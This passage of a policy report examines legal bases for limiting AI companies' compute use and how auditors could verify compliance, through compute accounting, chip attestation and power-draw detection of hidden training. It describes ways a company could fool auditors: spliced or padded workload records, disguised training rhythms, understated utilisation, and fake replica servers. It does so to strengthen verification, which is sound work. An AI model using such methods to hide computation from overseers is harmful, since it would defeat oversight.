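An end-use control applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a covered item, including foreign companies that have never applied to BIS for anything. It takes effect at the time of the transaction if the supplier knows about the controlled use. A supplier that goes ahead without a licence faces the ordinary penalties.

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that a supplier may need a licence if it knows that a foreign cloud provider will use the chips to train models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. A provider may need a licence if it starts using chips it already has for such training. American citizens and companies may need one to support the training in any way, including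 by providing services. In each case, the requirement depends on whether the party knows that the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or help to develop weapons of mass destruction.

In its statement, BIS interpreted existing controls on weapons and military intelligence and did not create a new one. The statement is still a useful precedent because it shows that export law can distinguish training from other uses of the same chip. But such a control can be narrow, because a supplier might learn that a tenant in Johor trains language models for a firm in Shanghai but will rarely know that the firm plans to give the model to an intelligence service. The statement also specifies no quantity, so it applies equally to one qualifying training run and to a hundred.

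BIS can write a quantity into an end-use control, as it did with the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. Limiting the share of a data center's computing that goes to a particular use, such as training, would be harder. If suppliers needed a licence for any data center that would use more than 20% of its chip-hours for training, Nvidia would have to rely on Alder's forecast, and Alder might honestly forecast 10% but reach 40% a year later.

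### A later change of use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can deal with that case because an in-country transfer includes a change in end use. Whoever controls the chips at the time must get the licence, which BIS says could be the owner, the data center's operator or another party making the transfer. The ordinary penalties apply again, and BIS has also threatened to put foreigners who help evade the November rule on the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that need a licence for American goods. That threat is weaker for now because BIS has suspended until January 10, 2027 a rule that would extend such restrictions to listed companies' majority-owned affiliates.

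If BIS made large-scale training a controlled end use, Alder might need a licence to move 1,000 chips in Johor from serving customers to training. Requiring a licence for each switch would be unworkable because a cloud provider may reassign chips every hour. A control that applied only when the computing used for training exceeded a set monthly amount would be easier to follow.

### Whether renting out chips is an export

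BIS has long held that renting out computing capacity is not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS took a similar view of letting a foreigner use software on an American server, provided the user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

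The November rule mostly works around these opinions. It controls the chips' delivery to a data center, or a later change in how the data center uses them, but does not define the rental itself as an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position considerably without overturning it. The focus on delivery and use also explains why the rule leaves out data centers in the United States. If Alder rents chips in Texas to a company in Beijing, the chips are neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country.

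A foreign operator could still argue that BIS reads the word "transfer" too broadly, because the chips stay in the same building under the same owner and do the same kind of work for a new customer. BIS can reply that the act covers a change of use as well as a change of user, and that computing for a Chinese laboratory is a different use from computing for a Malaysian bank. The act exempts BIS from the usual public-comment requirements and from most judicial review of its rules, so a court may not consider the question until BIS penalises someone.

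### The dispute over past rentals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the industry also disagree about whether earlier controls covered chips that Chinese companies rented before November 2026. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and describes the existing licence requirement as covering exports "for" companies headquartered in China. If "for" includes a tenant who uses the chips over a network, some suppliers broke the law when they sold chips to data centers with Chinese customers. But Wiley says earlier controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access.

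BIS's earlier statements mostly support the operators. The May 2026 guidance let legitimate data centers keep using their chips. Crowell & Moring (2026) summarised the guidance's licence requirement as covering chips "destined for" companies with Chinese headquarters, wording that fits a company that receives chips better than one that rents them. The firm also advised anyone who might have violated the requirement to consider voluntary disclosure. BIS presented the November rule as a way to stop companies circumventing existing restrictions, which suggests a gap in the law more than a long series of violations.

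The operators' argument seems strong for ordinary cloud rentals. It is weaker when a Chinese company chose the chips, reserved the whole building for years and managed the servers, because such a tenant looks much like the chips' end user.

It is also unclear which transaction BIS would be licensing under the 90-day deadline for existing services, because an operator that keeps serving the same Chinese tenant on the same chips makes no new export and changes no use. This may be why BIS threatened "future export restrictions" instead of the usual fines. BIS can restrict an operator's next shipment without proving that the current service is illegal.

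### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this question by adding foreigners' remote access to controlled items to the activities that BIS may regulate. BIS could then require a licence for renting out chips to foreigners, even when the chips are in the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law by early December. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

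Commerce has also tried to use emergency economic powers, which cover transactions involving foreign interests. In January 2024 it proposed to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. Neither the bill nor the proposal would affect an American company that trains its own models on its own chips.

### A new statute or the Defense Production Act

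Congress could directly limit what companies use their computing capacity for. A statute could define AI R&D, cap the computing capacity a company may use for it, give an agency the power to inspect, and set penalties large enough to matter to a company that spends billions on research. It could cover an American company's chips both at home and abroad. California's SB 27 would do part of this at the state level, but companies could challenge it as a burden on interstate commerce, and Congress could override it.

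The Institute for Progress divides its recommendations similarly. It asks BIS to work on chipmaking equipment, gaps in chip controls and information about chip sales. It asks Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research. Its criteria also say that a policy should not create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. A permanent power to decide what companies may compute would need strong safeguards to meet that criterion.

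The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, might let the president act without waiting for Congress. Title I lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. In the early 1950s the government used it to divide steel, copper and aluminium between military and civilian production. A president could probably use it to reserve computing capacity for defence work.

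A ceiling on AI R&D would be a much less natural use of the Defense Production Act. Congress wrote the act to increase the supply of what the country needs for its defence, whereas the ceiling is meant to reduce AI research. The president would have to argue that slower AI research promotes the national defence, and courts have recently been sceptical when the executive finds sweeping new powers in old statutes. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. The penalty is also small. A wilful violation of Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The prison term might deter executives, but the fine is less than the price of one H100. Congress also grants the allocation power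 for only a few years at a time.

The Defense Production Act is more clearly useful for collecting information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the act to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Agreements among companies

Companies could also agree to limit research, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Justice Department has also treated joint delays to research as a violation, suing the large American carmakers in 1969 for allegedly conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment.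 The carmakers settled. An agreement to delay a dangerous technology would have a better purpose, but it would still restrict what competitors develop.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

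The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements alone are not enough. A promise a company makes independently, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research, is not an agreement. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to regulate them. So Birch and its rivals may lobby together for a 15% ceiling on research, but they take a serious risk if they adopt the same ceiling by private agreement. A plaintiff who won could collect three times the damages.

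Most of the antitrust experts who responded in *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop private lawsuits. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more protection. It gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for the national defence, if the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this section in 2020 to coordinate the distribution of medical supplies. Using it for a pacing agreement would be new, but easier to defend than a compulsory ceiling under Title I, because the companies would have consented.

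### Which limits each legal basis can carry

| Legal basis | Location limit | Customer limit | Purpose limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | Yes, for the licensed chips | Yes, for the licensed chips | Probably, for the licensed chips abroad |
| Validated end user status | Yes, across the fleet | Yes | Possible, if companies value the status enough to accept it |
| End-use control, including later changes of use | Poorly suited | Yes, abroad | Abroad, for uses that BIS lists as threats |
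| Remote Access Security Act, if enacted | No | Yes, for foreign users, including in the United States | Only for foreign users |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Doubtful | Yes, to give defence customers priority | Doubtful as a ceiling on research |
| New federal statute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement among companies | High antitrust risk | High antitrust risk | High antitrust risk without government sponsorship |

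A new statute is therefore the only secure basis for a compulsory limit on what American companies use their chips for at home. Congress would need to state that the statute also covers their chips abroad, because American courts presume that statutes apply only within the United States. Otherwise Birch could keep its Texas data centers within the limit and move the rest of its research to Malaysia, where an American company no longer needs an export licence.

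## How could auditors check a company's use of its computing capacity?

Auditors could check a location limit with methods that mostly exist today, and could check a customer limit a little less reliably. A purpose limit is much harder to check because auditors would have to find out what a company's chips computed and how the company used the results. The most developed proposal is compute accounting, in which auditors check whether a company's declared work accounts for nearly all of its available chip-hours. This can show that little computing went undeclared, but auditors would still need access to the company's staff and records to judge whether the declared work was permitted.

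### What an inspector has to know

To check a limit on where chips are located, an inspector needs each chip's serial number and the address of the building it is in. Moving thousands of chips takes trucks, paperwork and weeks of installation, so the inspector can learn most of what matters from occasional visits.

To check compliance with a customer limit, auditors need billing records and information about who owns each customer. A customer can hide behind a front company in another country, but customers sign contracts and pay bills, so auditors usually have some documents to trace.

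To check a purpose limit, an inspector needs to know which workloads, or individual jobs, a company runs on its chips. The company can change these in seconds without moving a chip or signing anything. Even the content of a workload may not show its purpose, because inference looks the same whether a customer ordered it or Birch wants the output as training data. Records such as training code and customers' messages would show the purpose, but they are also the ones Birch has the best reasons to keep private.

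According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), leading developers probably track their compute carefully to control costs and plan ahead. The main difficulty is sorting that compute by use.

### The tools of export enforcement

BIS relies mainly on companies' own reports, customer screening and site visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates these and several newer methods by how reliably they would catch state-backed buyers, shell companies and brokers who sell to forbidden destinations. The ratings are its authors' judgements, not test results. The table matches each method to the kind of limit it would help to check.

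| Method | Limit | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Location | High |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | Location | High |
| Measurement of signal delay to trusted servers | Location | High |
| Live video inspection | Location | Medium |
| Tracing of shipping documents | Location | Low |
| Closer screening of customers and their owners | Customer | Medium |
| Audit of the compute a provider supplies to each customer | Customer | Medium |
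| Comparison of declared use with line of business | Purpose | Low |

Only one method mainly concerns the purpose of the computing, and it is one of the weakest. It can flag a small biology laboratory that rents an implausible amount of compute, but it would reveal nothing about Birch, because research and customer service are both ordinary business for an AI company.

Site visits deserve their high rating only if inspectors test the equipment. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to replace servers that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Switching on a few of the servers would probably have exposed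 the fraud.

BIS could also order an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would be difficult if the chip were already in another country. It could check a chip's location more cheaply by measuring signal delays. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a trusted server receives a chip's reply within ten milliseconds of sending a request, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia is developing software that uses this method, and a network of trusted servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An owner could defeat the check by taking control of one of the servers. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location verification on exported AI chips.

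Auditors could check a limit on individual customers by estimating the operations each one performed from the number of chips it rented, their speed and the hours they ran, and then comparing the estimate with the customer's bills. To catch a customer that splits its work among several providers, the providers would have to share information, much as banks do to detect fraud.

BIS could not do all this itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, about a tenth of what Megaspeed alone spent on Nvidia servers, and that money has to cover every kind of export that BIS controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that even this sum would not fully close the gap in resources, and that private companies should do much of the checking. But BIS has no system for accrediting private auditors. CSIS's *Trump Administration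 Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties for export violations are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Higher penalties may deter companies that expect BIS to catch them, but they do not help BIS find out how companies are using their chips.

### How compute accounting works

In compute accounting, a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, outsiders verify the register, and the operator then shows that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this method, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works through it in more detail. Both reports mainly concern agreements between countries such as the United States and China, where the cheater may be a government with an intelligence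 service. A government that checks a company on its own territory has an easier task, because it can send inspectors, demand records and prosecute executives.

The auditors first count the company's chips, including those it rents, and confirm that they work. They then record how many hours each chip is active, for example with electricity meters on the servers. This gives the total chip-hours that the company has to explain. This method does not cover chips in data centers that the auditors do not know about.

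Next, the company declares its workloads, providing the code, data, and models for each, along with a record of which chips ran it and when. To stop the company from fabricating records later, the auditors can require it to file a hash of each record when the work is done. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing all traffic into and out of a data center so that auditors can later check declared workloads against it.

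The auditors then re-run a random sample of the declared work to see whether it produces the declared results. Finally, they subtract the chip-hours needed for the verified work from the metered total.

### Re-running a sample

Auditors can spot-check training using checkpoints, the snapshots of a model that developers regularly save during training. They choose two consecutive checkpoints at random, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier one, and see whether the result matches the later one. To check inference, they send a random sample of past requests to the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

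Auditors have a good chance of catching a false declaration by checking a fairly small random sample of its segments. If 3% of the segments are false, 100 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95). If each check takes 1,000 chip-hours, all 100 take 100,000 chip-hours, or about 0.14% of what 100,000 chips provide in a month.

The company will not want to hand its code to outsiders, and the auditors can't fully trust results from the company's own machines. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a separate cluster of chips that both sides help secure. The auditors would supply and guard the chips, while the company would control what information left the building, perhaps only a pass or fail for each check. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", but an American company and an American auditor should find it easier to agree on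 such a setup than two rival governments would.

A dishonest company could still try to fool the test by splicing together records from different training runs, with so few false joins that a random sample would probably miss them. Tests that take little compute, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's weights, could help if auditors ran them on every segment. The company could also declare the same job twice, or pad its declared code with calculations it never ran, so that the work seemed to need more chip-hours than it did. Of these ways to inflate a declaration, Baker and colleagues consider padding the hardest to counter.

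Even an honest company's results may not exactly match the auditors', because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips, and sometimes even on the same chip. The auditors therefore have to decide how close a match must be.

### A month of Birch's compute

Suppose Birch has 100,000 H100s and the auditors examine a 30-day period. If all the chips are active throughout, the total is 100,000 × 30 × 24 = 72 million chip-hours. If verified workloads account for 97% of that total, the remaining 2.16 million chip-hours are equivalent to 3,000 chips running all month.

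A training run of 10^25 operations takes 2.8 million chip-hours even at peak speed, and about 7 million at a more realistic 40% of peak. Birch therefore could not have hidden one in that month, but it could have hidden three runs of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. If 3% stayed unexplained every month, Birch would have enough chip-hours for a run of 10^25 in a little over three months, so the auditors would have to keep a running total instead of clearing each month separately.

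If the law limits the share of compute a company may use for some purpose, the unexplained share is the margin of error. Suppose Birch may use 20% of its chip-hours for AI R&D and declares 18%, but another 3% is unexplained. If that 3% was also research, the true figure is 21% and Birch has broken the law. The auditors could be sure of compliance only if Birch declared 17% or less. A law could count unexplained chip-hours as research, which would give Birch a strong reason to keep good records.

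### Why chip efficiency matters

The figure of 97% depends on how fast the chips worked. Re-running a job helps auditors establish how many operations it needed, and they then have to convert those operations into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = verified operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software, and training commonly reaches about 50%.

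Suppose Birch declares a utilisation of 40%, and the auditors use this figure to account for 97% of its 72 million chip-hours. If Birch's engineers had secretly reached 45%, the same work would have taken only 62.1 million chip-hours, leaving 9.9 million for something else. Auditors who cannot rule out 45% have to treat all 9.9 million as unexplained.

| Highest utilisation the auditors cannot rule out | Chip-hours explained (million) | Chip-hours unexplained (million) | Operations Birch could have hidden |
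|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69.8 | 2.2 | 0.3 × 10^25 |
| 42% | 66.5 | 5.5 | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 62.1 | 9.9 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 55.9 | 16.1 | 2.9 × 10^25 |

Five percentage points of uncertainty about utilization can raise the unaccounted-for compute from too little for a run of 10^25 operations to more than enough. Auditors could assume 50% utilization to be safe, but an honest company running at 40% would then seem to be hiding more than a fifth of its compute. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what comparable companies achieve in practice, and giving less efficient companies technical help to reach that level.

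Inference probably makes the problem worse, because chips that serve customers spend much of their time waiting for memory or for the next request. Suppose Birch uses half its chip-hours to serve customers and declares 5% utilisation for those hours. If it actually reached 6%, the one-point difference would have freed 6 million chip-hours.

Physical measurements can narrow the range. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared declared workloads with the electric current a chip drew. But the energy needed for each operation varies too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested Nvidia's older A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure fell to 5.9% under the assumption that the auditor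 could re-run the declared work, along with other restrictions. For Birch's 100,000 H100s, 5.9% would still be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a month.

### Auditors inside the company

Even perfect accounting would not show whether Birch had complied with a purpose limit. A re-run request produces the same answer whether it came from a bank or from Birch's own researchers. To tell the difference, auditors would have to match requests to paying customers and check that Birch did not use the answers for training. For research that might improve both safety and capabilities, auditors would also need to read the code and question the people who wrote it.

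The AI Futures Project wants auditors to work inside AI companies with the same access as privileged employees. It also describes several lower levels of access, starting with public information and answers to a fixed list of questions. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready.

Anthropic has begun to allow something close to this kind of access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

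METR had earlier worked under much tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not ask for any redactions. Under the new terms, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

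These terms allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

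METR's work shows that a company can let outsiders into its systems and keep operating. It is weaker evidence that auditors could enforce a purpose limit, because METR was assessing risk and the speed of AI research, not checking whether a company had complied with a legal ceiling. The workload would also be very different. If six people audited a month of Birch's computing, each would have to cover 12 million chip-hours, so they would have to rely heavily on samples and automated tools. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to help with audits, but auditors would need some assurance that the company had not tampered with those systems.

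### Whistleblowers

A company that wanted to disguise a large research programme would need many employees to cooperate or at least to be unaware of the deception. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. Any employee involved might report a violation, but a researcher who knows what her team did may not know that the company declared it as customer service. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees confidentially check the relevant parts of their employer's declarations.

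They also recommend that companies regularly send staff to meet the auditors in a building the auditors control. If everyone goes, a visit does not identify a whistleblower. Financial rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips contribute to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023.

The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be sufficient to verify a limit on compute if the penalties for cheating were harsh enough. A government could set this up quickly, without new hardware. But a company could confine knowledge of a violation to a few loyal employees. As AI systems take over more of the research, the company would also need fewer people to carry out a violation, so fewer people could report it.

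### Attestations from the chips

Chips could also help produce the evidence. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software. For each workload, this software could sign a certificate, called an attestation, that records the code, model and data used to produce each result. If the company could not switch the software off, it could not omit a workload from its declaration.

Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their secret data without either seeing the other's. Auditors could use it to inspect a workload without taking a copy of the model. Nvidia already offers a version, and the UK AI Security Institute has used existing implementations to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

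Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to stop a determined government. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers can't fix some hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about domestic rules, because an AI company would probably have to physically tamper with its own data centers to break the protections. This seems reasonable, since such tampering would need accomplices and leave evidence. But a certificate shows only what a chip ran, so auditors would still have to find out why the company ran it.

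### Trade secrets, privacy and independence

Companies have good reason to worry about their secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also lists compute data as too commercially sensitive to publish.

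This is a bigger problem for public risk assessments than for enforcement. METR has to persuade readers who cannot see the evidence, whereas the auditors of a purpose limit could give their evidence to a regulator in confidence and publish only whether the company had complied. The auditors would still remember what they learned and could take it to a competitor. A government could reduce that risk by barring them from working for one for several years, though this would make it harder to recruit people with the necessary skills.

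Customers' privacy is harder to protect. Auditors who re-run inference need real requests, which may contain medical questions or a client's legal papers, and the company has to store those requests until the auditors have chosen their sample. Auditors could re-run the requests in the sealed cluster, so that nobody reads them and only the result of the comparison leaves. But a match would show only that the model gave the recorded answer, so auditors would also need account and payment records to establish that the request came from a real customer. If some customers could opt out, Birch could hide its own research among the requests that auditors could not examine.

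An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays it. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company still chooses whom to admit and what they may publish, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. A legal mandate could remove that reason if the government assigned the auditors and paid them from a levy on the whole industry. The AI Futures Project suggests either certified private auditors, like the organisations that accredit colleges or inspect ships, or a government agency, which might need an act of Congress to compel audits.

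Government auditors would depend less on the companies, but they would give the government a detailed view of its most powerful technology firms and their customers. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power. They recommend limiting verification to very large amounts of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

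## Can physical measurements tell training from inference?

Physical measurements can distinguish training from inference on a single chip in the laboratory and in simulated data centers, but the main experiments have not yet covered a real data center. The measurements could help auditors check that a building set aside for inference is not also used for training. They are much less useful for determining how much training a company does, which auditors would need to know under a limit such as "20% for AI R&D". They are still attractive because a meter on a power cable works without the company's records and reveals little about its code or customers.

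### Why training and inference look different

When thousands of chips train a model together, each chip processes its own share of the data and works out how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange these changes, called gradients, and combine them before the next step. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging data, so the cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) model this cycle in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using published measurements. In their model, calculation fills 55% to 80% of each step, and power drops by around 30% for the rest.

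Inference follows users' demand. Servers constantly add new requests and remove finished ones, so the chips have no lasting shared rhythm.

The difference in network traffic is even larger. A token, the short piece of text that a model reads or writes at a time, takes up about four bytes. A rack of 72 chips that generates 100,000 tokens a second therefore sends less than half a megabyte of text per second. The gradients of a model with a trillion weights take up about a terabyte at one byte each, and in ordinary training the chips exchange them at every step.

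These differences are clearest in large training runs. A small model can train on a single chip, without exchanging gradients with other chips. Some inference, such as a long series of automated tests on a new model, is also regular enough to resemble training.

### A laboratory test on one chip

Kimpson's November 2026 experiment measured the supply current of one Nvidia H200. A probe clamped to the power cable took almost 200,000 readings a second for a total of 23.4 hours. During that time the chip trained a small language model with 168 million weights, ran it for inference, did calculations unrelated to AI, or sat idle. Some of the training ran between or alongside declared inference, as training might if a company wanted to hide it.

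Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work (reading prompts, writing answers and idling), with no examples of training. The detector scores each five-second stretch of electrical current by how much it differs from those recordings. To evade it, a company would have to make its training look like its own declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. The 188 include 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on, which Kimpson counted as detected.

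The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was active for only half an hour. For inference alone, Kimpson could not rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. Even one every 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large site. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor, auditors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Auditors could choose to respond only when many chips raised alarms together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips, but the experiment tested only one chip.

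The detector also depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, a mistake inspectors would quickly notice. A more serious problem arises if a company secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recordings, because the detector may then treat training as normal and miss it later, with no false alarms to reveal the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control what ran during the recordings and periodically test the detector with known training. They would also have to record on several days, because a detector based on a short recording from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary answer-writing on other days.

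An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. For example, the alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran calculations unrelated to AI. A company that serves dozens of models would have to let inspectors record every kind of work it declares, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works in that case.

Earlier detectors learned from examples of training. Kimpson reports that one by Gargiulo and Kulp recognised training from a chip's current with 97% accuracy. Another, by Rahman and Tajdari, reached 98% using readings from the chip itself, which its owner could falsify. Their detection rates for some disguised training fell to 48% and 43% respectively, although Gargiulo and Kulp raised theirs to at least 98% by adding another test. Kimpson also tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on the new recordings. One classified all prompt-reading as training,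 and the other missed the best-hidden run. So a detector that works well in one laboratory may fail on another company's models.

### A simulated data center

Auditors probably could not attach a probe to every chip. A meter on a building's power supply would be more practical, but it would measure thousands of chips at once. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach on simulated power data in an October 2026 paper. The simulated data center used 90% of its peak power for either one large training run or inference, and several smaller training jobs ran in the background in both cases.

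Their detector looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training. A test for one fixed frequency works poorly, because overheating chips and congested networks change the length of each step. The detector therefore cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

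score = (1/36) × [sum of *L* along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves]

*L* is the logarithm of how far the signal at a given frequency stands above the typical level in that frame. A path's score rises when it follows a strong signal and falls by one point for each step up or down in frequency. The path can therefore track a training rhythm that drifts slowly, but the random fluctuations of inference add little to its score.

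The detector found at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large run. A fixed-frequency test found 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would still mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the scores over a whole day, which produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They also tried eight ways to disguise the rhythm of training. The most successful hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87% of the runs that used it. In an experiment on a real chip, with a model of only 30 million weights, training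 with this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for large models, a company that escaped detection would still lose almost half its effective training compute.

These results are less certain than the laboratory ones because they depend on the simulation. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own model of inference and did not check it against measured power. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in power use, and operators may install them anyway to protect the electricity grid. Auditors could place a meter between the batteries and the chips if the company gave them access.

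### Detecting training is easier than measuring it

A purpose limit will usually allow a company to do some training, so auditors need to know how much it does. They cannot determine this from the rhythm of the power supply. Total energy use seems a better but still unreliable guide. Every operation takes energy, but the amount depends on the length and values of the numbers and on the chip's voltage, all of which the company controls.

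In their earlier work on power readings, Kimpson and colleagues derived an upper bound on hidden computing. In simplified form it is

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the energy of declared work + uncertainty about overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

Suppose a company's declared work could plausibly take anywhere from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours, and the meter reads 100. If the work took only 80, the company had 20 megawatt-hours left for hidden work, and it could get more computing from them by choosing work that needs little energy per operation. On Nvidia's A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a schedule that could hide computing equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. A meter reading alone therefore could not show whether a company used 20% or 50% of its chips for research.

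A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring companies to separate the two uses physically. Suppose Birch, with its million chips, must use 70% for external inference. It could place 700,000 chips in buildings reserved for inference, and auditors would only have to check that no training took place there. Birch could not use those chips for research when customers were asleep, but it could still produce training data there by running its own models, since that is physically inference too.

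### Limits on network bandwidth

A regulator could also make large training runs impractical in buildings reserved for inference. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data center into pods of chips and restricting traffic into and out of each pod. A pod would be a rack of 72 chips with just enough memory to run the largest permitted model. A router that both sides had agreed on would send each request to a random pod, making it hard to pass work between pods.

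Lucid Computing, which develops verification systems, chose a cap that even busy inference should not reach:

| Traffic of one 72-chip pod | Megabytes per second |
|---|---|
| Text leaving | 1–2 |
| Text arriving | 5–6 |
| Requests with many images arriving | 30–60 |
| Proposed cap in each direction | 125 |

Suppose a company tried to train a model with 60 trillion weights, which Lucid Computing takes to be ten times the size of current frontier models. The weights and other data needed for training would take up about 480 terabytes, which would require the fast memory of at least 36 pods. In ordinary training, each pod would have to transfer about 3.3 terabytes per step. At the cap, each transfer would take more than seven hours, while the calculations would take nine seconds.

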